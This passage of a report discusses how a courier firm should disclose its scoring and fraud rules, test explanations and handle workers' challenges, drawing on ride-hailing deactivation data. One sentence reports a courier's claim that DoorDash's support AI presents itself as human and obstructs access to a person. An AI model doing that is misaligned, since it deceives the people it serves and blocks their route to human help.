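Couriers may lose trust in representatives who can't explain everything to them. Representatives should be free to say that a rule is unfair and why, even if they can't disclose an exact figure. An independent auditor is a reasonable substitute where couriers have no union, but an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has less reason to press an objection. Letting couriers elect someone to help choose the auditor would reduce that problem.

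### What the courier firm should publish, delay and restrict

The firm keeps its formula, counts cancelled orders as refusals and publishes the result. Suppose it also flags an order for possible fraud if the courier's phone is more than 300 metres from the address when the courier marks the order as delivered. It could then divide its information as follows.

| Information | Who sees it | When |
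|---|---|---|
| The three inputs, their weights and the cutoff | All couriers | On the first working day and before any change |
| How the firm counts late, refused and cancelled orders | All couriers | On the first working day and before any change |
| A courier's own score and delivery records | That courier | Every week |
| Individual customer ratings | That courier, without names or addresses | Monthly, or sooner through the contact person |
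| That random checks take place, how often, and the penalty | All couriers | Before the checks start |
| Which couriers the firm will check | Only the staff who run the checks | The courier learns the result after the check |
| The 300-metre limit for fraud alerts | Representatives or an auditor | Before the firm uses it |
| Other couriers' scores and shifts | Representatives or an auditor, without names | On request |

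The weights belong in the first row because hiding them would protect very little once cancelled orders count as refusals.

There is a better case for withholding the 300-metre limit. A courier who knew the limit could mark orders as delivered from 290 metres away, but honest couriers don't need it to do the job. The firm should still tell all couriers that it compares the phone's location with the address and that they must hand over the order before marking it as delivered. If an employer can't explain what honest workers should do without revealing the secret, they probably need to know it to do their job.

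If the firm accuses a courier of fraud, it must show them the evidence, including the recorded location and time, because they may be able to show that the phone's location was wrong or that the customer came out to meet them. This will slowly reveal the distance limit. If the firm accuses one courier at 310 metres and ignores another at 290, the two can work out that the limit lies between those distances. The firm shouldn't withhold evidence to keep the limit secret, but random checks on orders within it would make that knowledge less useful.

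Representatives can judge the limit by its results. Each month, the firm could tell them how many orders it flagged, how many couriers it accused and how many accusations it withdrew. If most of the withdrawn accusations come from one estate of tower blocks where phones lose their signal, the representatives can ask for a different limit there without telling every courier what the limit is.

The firm should write down the trick each restriction is meant to prevent and set a date to review the restriction with the representatives. If couriers have worked out the 300-metre limit by then, the firm should publish it, since secrecy would only disadvantage those who don't know it.

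## Test the explanation and give workers a way to challenge decisions

After the courier firm has decided what to tell its couriers, it needs to test whether the messages help them. A good explanation leads couriers to challenge more of the wrong decisions without challenging more of the right ones. The firm can't judge this from acceptance, trust ratings or the number of complaints, because a convincing false reason improves all three. Couriers also need someone who can act on a challenge. Going by the figures from ride-hailing, drivers' chances of winning a challenge seem to depend heavily on the kind of case and on who helps them.

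### Why approval is a poor measure

Suppose four deliveries were late because a road was closed, but the firm's message blames the courier's choice of route. A courier who believes the message will accept the score, may trust the firm more for giving a reason, and won't complain. The firm would see the same reactions if the message were true.

The number of complaints can also change even if the quality of decisions does not. It may fall because couriers have learned that nobody answers, or rise because complaining has become easier. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, reports early research showing that a significant proportion of people who bring dismissal claims use AI in their applications. Workers' use of AI could likewise increase the number of complaints a firm receives.

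Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI and concluded that trust and confidence ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on it appropriately. Counting how often people agree with the AI, as eight of the studies did, has the same weakness. The review offers little evidence about how couriers behave, and 20 of its studies used novices, but the courier firm can score right and wrong decisions separately too.

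### A trial in which acceptance misleads

Suppose the firm compares couriers who receive no explanation with couriers who receive a new, persuasive message. A reviewer who doesn't know which decisions the couriers challenged checks the records and finds 100 right and 100 wrong decisions in each group. The last column shows what might happen if a third group received a list of its late deliveries instead.

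| | No explanation | Persuasive message | List of late deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions challenged | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong decisions challenged | 30 | 18 | 50 |
| Decisions accepted | 75% | 87% | 71% |
| Gap between the two challenge rates | 10 points | 10 points | 42 points |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 70 | 82 | 50 |

The persuasive message raises acceptance by 12 points and cuts challenges from 50 to 26. But the gap between the two challenge rates stays at 10 points, and 12 more wrong decisions go uncorrected. The list of deliveries exposes mistakes much better but has the lowest acceptance of the three messages. A firm that chose its message by acceptance would therefore choose the persuasive one, which leaves the most mistakes uncorrected.

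The success rate of challenges would also mislead the firm. Without an explanation, 30 of 50 challenges are justified (60%), compared with 18 of 26 (69%) with the persuasive message. The remaining cases are stronger on average only because the message has discouraged many of the other couriers from complaining.

The gap also has limits. Couriers are 1.5 times as likely to challenge a wrong decision as a right one without an explanation, and 2.25 times as likely with the persuasive message, so the message looks like an improvement if the firm divides the rates instead of subtracting them. Reporting both rates and adding up what the mistakes cost is safer. If each review takes €5 of a supervisor's time, the persuasive message saves the firm €120. But if each uncorrected mistake costs a courier the €12 that early choice of shifts is worth, couriers lose €144.

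The harm is harder to notice when most decisions are right. Suppose only 50 decisions in 1,000 are wrong and couriers challenge them at the same rates as before. The persuasive message cuts challenges from 205 to 85, while the number of wrong decisions left standing rises from 35 to 41. A manager who sees 120 fewer complaints could easily miss the six additional uncorrected mistakes.

A trial of this size is also imprecise. The fall from 30 to 18 is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, and the estimated change in the gap could be off by about 15 points in either direction. The firm would need about 900 right and 900 wrong decisions in each group to measure that change to within five points.

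### What to measure instead

The firm can ask some couriers whether their score seems right before they read the reasons, and again afterwards. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a similar two-step method. Asking twice shows whether the reasons led couriers to drop valid complaints about wrong scores or helped them notice errors they had first accepted, which a single question at the end would miss.

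Another test is whether couriers can predict the next decision. The firm could ask whether someone with an on-time rate of 82, an acceptance rate of 66 and a customer rating of 90 would choose first. The answer is no, because the score is 41 + 19.8 + 18 = 78.8. A courier who remembers only that 82 was enough last time will get this wrong. Half the questions should have the answer yes. If the questions were about real couriers and 70 of 100 choose first, someone who always said yes would be right 70% of the time. Predicting decisions correctly is not enough by itself, since in the apartment-price experiments, people who understood a model best could still miss its errors.

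Reading time helps the firm interpret these answers. The shortest of the courier's three messages takes about six seconds to read. If couriers spend longer on a fuller version and make better predictions, the extra reading is worthwhile. If they spend longer and predict no better, the extra detail is probably hindering them. The app can record only how long a message stays open, even if the phone is lying on a table, so the firm should compare medians and ignore small differences.

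To tell real improvement from gaming, the firm has to check results that don't count towards the score. Suppose couriers accept an average of 77 jobs in every 100, up from 70. If completed deliveries also rise by seven, customers have benefited. If completed deliveries stay at 70 and seven more customers cancel soon after a courier accepts, the firm should investigate those orders. It should also compare these figures with those of couriers who haven't yet received the message, because better weather alone could improve punctuality everywhere.

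Averages can hide harm to some couriers. Suppose a message raises the share of wrong decisions that 80 fluent readers challenge from 30% to 50%, but lowers it from 30% to 10% for 20 couriers who know the language less well. The overall rate rises to 42%, even though a fifth of the workforce now challenges fewer wrong decisions. The drivers' union reports in The Stand's *UW study* (2023) that 83% of ride-hailing drivers in a Seattle survey did not speak English as a first language. The firm should therefore break down each result by language and by time in the job. Translation may solve part of the problem. Seattle's labour office offers a model deactivation notice in English and 16 other languages, listed in *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Resources*.

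### What a challenge needs

A worker can't rebut a vague accusation. Under Chicago's rules, a company can remove a driver for a "public safety concern" that the rules don't list. NBC Chicago's *'Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless* reports that companies had used this category for 4,131 drivers since 2019. It also describes a driver who spent three weeks finding out why Uber had removed her. A passenger had accused her of spitting, which she denies. Lyft then removed her too and told her by email that it had no information about the incident. A reason is specific enough if the worker knows what evidence would disprove it. For example, a driver who knows the trip and the alleged act can look for dashcam footage.

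The worker also needs the underlying data. In September 2026, the Fair Work Commission ordered Uber to reinstate an Australian driver whom three passengers had accused of speeding while using a phone. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that Uber's records put the driver at 89 km/h in a 40 km/h zone on one trip, but that the commissioner found the raw data inadequate to support Uber's figures. He also found that Uber had given the driver too little detail about the complaints to answer them properly.

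Uber is appealing, arguing that the commissioner ignored the risk of revealing who had complained and played down the danger to passengers. The objection is serious because a driver may be able to identify a passenger from the time and place of a trip. But it is a stronger reason to protect the complainant than to hide the accusation. For serious allegations, a platform could suspend the driver with pay while an independent person questions both sides. It could also keep the raw speed data, which reveals nothing about the passenger.

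Someone must be able to find out whether the decision was wrong and have the power to reverse it. Having a human reviewer does not guarantee this. Knowles and Green (2026), in *Uber deactivation blunder*, describe a Chicago driver whose genuine temporary licence Uber rejected as fake. Uber denied her appeal, then reactivated her account after about three months, days after a television station asked about it. The company said a human, not AI, had made the mistake. A second reviewer who checked the licence with the office that issued it could have corrected the error much sooner.

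Workers also have to be able to reach that person. A food courier and union delegate told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that DoorDash's support AI presents itself as human at first and makes it hard for workers to get through to a real person. DoorDash did not respond to the publication before its deadline. The courier firm can avoid this problem by putting a name and phone number in every message about a lost shift or suspension.

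Finally, firms need a deadline for answering challenges. An Uber spokesperson said the company resolves 99% of appeals within three days, but WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* describes a courier whose appeal took several months. The courier firm allocates shifts weekly, so an answer that arrives after the next allocation is of little use. If the firm doesn't answer in time, it could give the courier first choice of shifts until it does, which would also give it a reason to be prompt.

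Seattle's law on deactivations combines several of these requirements. Platforms must set up a process for challenges and give workers the records behind a deactivation, as the Seattle Office of Labor Standards explains in *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*. From June 2027, the office will also be able to enforce a rule that the company must show a violation was more likely than not, whereas many drivers elsewhere still have to prove their innocence.

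### How often challenges succeed

Published reversal rates range from about 4% to 90%, largely because they count different people.

| Place | Cases counted | Reinstated or cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2019–2024 | 20,659 drivers whom platforms removed, whether or not they appealed | 3.7% |
| New York, survey | 154 drivers who had appealed against Uber | About 5% |
| Texas, survey | 40 workers whom platforms had cut off | Nearly half |
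| Seattle, 2021–2023 | Drivers who had the union's help | About 80% |
| New York, drivers' guild | Cases the guild opened | 90% |

The Chicago figure, from NBC Chicago, is the share of drivers who regained the city licence they lost when a platform removed them. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) gives a later total of over 30,000 removals, with fewer than 4% reinstated. Neither figure measures how often appeals succeed, because some drivers never appealed. The city's data also doesn't separate valid removals from mistakes.

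Both New York figures could be accurate, although they seem to contradict each other. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, says it got over 4,000 drivers reinstated in a year. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) contrasts this with a civil rights group's analysis of surveys that another drivers' organisation collected from deactivated drivers. Drivers who quickly got their accounts back may have had little reason to answer those surveys. Reinstatement also depends on the kind of case. In Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, the guild says drivers can return once they clear up a late inspection or missing paperwork, but false accusations by passengers are harder to handle.

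The Texas figure comes from Human Rights Watch (2025), which surveyed 127 platform workers there and cautions that the results don't generalise to others.

Seattle offers the most detailed evidence because Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023) could examine real case records. Their report, *Deactivation with and without Representation*, covers a dispute centre that the drivers' union ran for the city. Over half of the centre's 1,420 cases concerned minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy in place of an original, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). The drivers who got back onto the apps had waited a median of 111 days.

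The union presents the 80% reinstatement rate as proof that representation works, but the study didn't compare these drivers with similar drivers who had no help. Representation may well help, especially drivers who struggle with English. Lyft objected that the study also ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review. The reinstatement rate also depends on which cases a process accepts. Under a later agreement between Uber and the union, drivers can't appeal removals for sexual harassment or assault, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*.

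In Seattle, platforms removed white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour won reinstatement more often. Schwartz and colleagues infer that platforms were removing drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. A firm that compared only removal rates would have missed this difference, so the courier firm should also compare how often it reverses removals for each group.

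Tribunal rulings are a poor guide to how often employers make mistakes because so few cases end in a ruling. The Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* counts 4,841 new unfair dismissal claims in three months. In the same period, 4,030 cases settled without a decision, while the commission found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair. These figures cover ordinary employees, not platform workers. Drivers who reach a court can still lose. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) reports that a driver's AI-assisted arguments failed to identify a legal error that would have let the court intervene.

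The courier firm shouldn't set a target for its own reversal rate. A rate of 80% could mean that reviewers are open-minded or that the first decisions are often wrong, and a rate of 5% could mean that the first decisions are excellent or that the reviews fail to catch mistakes. To find out which, the firm needs someone independent to check a sample of the challenges it rejected.

### Whether control matters more than explanation

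A courier might rather be able to change a bad result than get a better explanation of it. Researchers call this ability outcome control. It plausibly matters more to fairness than explanation does, but the evidence from platform work is mostly indirect.

LAB University of Applied Sciences' *Beyond the Black Box* argues that transparency helps workers only if it leads to fair treatment. It cites a bachelor's thesis that surveyed 40 couriers for the delivery platform Wolt in Finland in April 2026. Couriers who thought the system was fair were much more satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect), and perceived transparency did not help predict satisfaction once the analysis accounted for fairness. This is weak evidence against explanations. Satisfied couriers may give everything high marks, and if transparency makes a system seem fairer, holding fairness constant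 hides that benefit. The survey also did not measure control.

In the article's other example, researchers at IIT Delhi found that food couriers who worked identical hours earned significantly different amounts because of how the software assigned orders. Their alternative system shared income up to ten times more evenly with little effect on delivery times. Even a clear explanation of the old system would not have changed those earnings. The experiment by Mirbabaie and colleagues points to the same conclusion.

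The courier firm could test the effect of control by giving some couriers a fuller explanation, some the right to swap one shift a month, and some both. It would have to ask the couriers who lost a shift in a swap as well as those who gained one, since giving one person control can leave another worse off. The right to challenge a decision avoids some of this conflict because it changes the result only when the firm made a mistake. But couriers would still need an explanation, since someone who doesn't know that the closed road counted against them has no reason to challenge the decision.

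### Trial, release and monitoring

With 100 couriers, the firm makes 100 decisions about shifts a week. If 5% are wrong, it would need 40 weeks to collect 100 wrong decisions for each of two groups. It also can't make mistakes on purpose to speed this up. Practice cases are a better start:

1. Check that the stated reasons are true, then ask about a dozen couriers to read the message and explain what they would do next. Include new couriers and people who read the language less easily.
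2. Give each courier copies of ten of their own past weekly results, five correct and five with planted errors, and tell them that some contain mistakes. Show the new message to a random half and ask everyone which results they would challenge. This gives 250 right and 250 wrong cases in each group, though ten answers from one courier tell the firm less than answers from ten couriers.
3. Set the pass mark beforehand. The message might pass if couriers challenge more wrong results and no more right ones, and if no language group does worse.
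4. Release the message at one depot first, because couriers who work together will show it to one another.
5. Each month, check 50 unchallenged decisions at random and correct any mistakes, including for couriers who never complained.

Couriers who know that the practice results contain mistakes will look harder than usual, so the comparison between groups is more useful than the rates themselves. The monthly check also gives only a rough estimate. If couriers leave 350 decisions unchallenged and four in a sample of 50 are wrong, the best estimate is 28 mistakes in total, but the true number could plausibly be from 11 to 66. Combining several months will narrow that range.

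The firm should also watch for these signs:

| What the firm sees | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers read for longer but predict no better | Overload | Move the calculation to the second layer and test again |
| Couriers close a long message within seconds, then ask the contact person what it said | Overload, or a message sent at a bad time | Send it after the shift and put the main reason first |
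| Couriers predict well but approve less | They object to the rule | Review the rule before changing the message |
| Acceptance rates rise but completed deliveries don't | Gaming | Examine cancelled orders and repair the measure |
| Punctuality improves while spills or injuries rise | Neglect of unmeasured work | Allow more time, or give care more weight |
| Challenges fall but the monthly check finds as many mistakes | The message is persuading couriers to accept errors | Return to the earlier message and reopen recent decisions |

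The manager who pays for reviews benefits when couriers challenge fewer decisions, so someone else should do the monthly check. The firm should send the results, including the number of mistakes nobody challenged, to the couriers' representatives.
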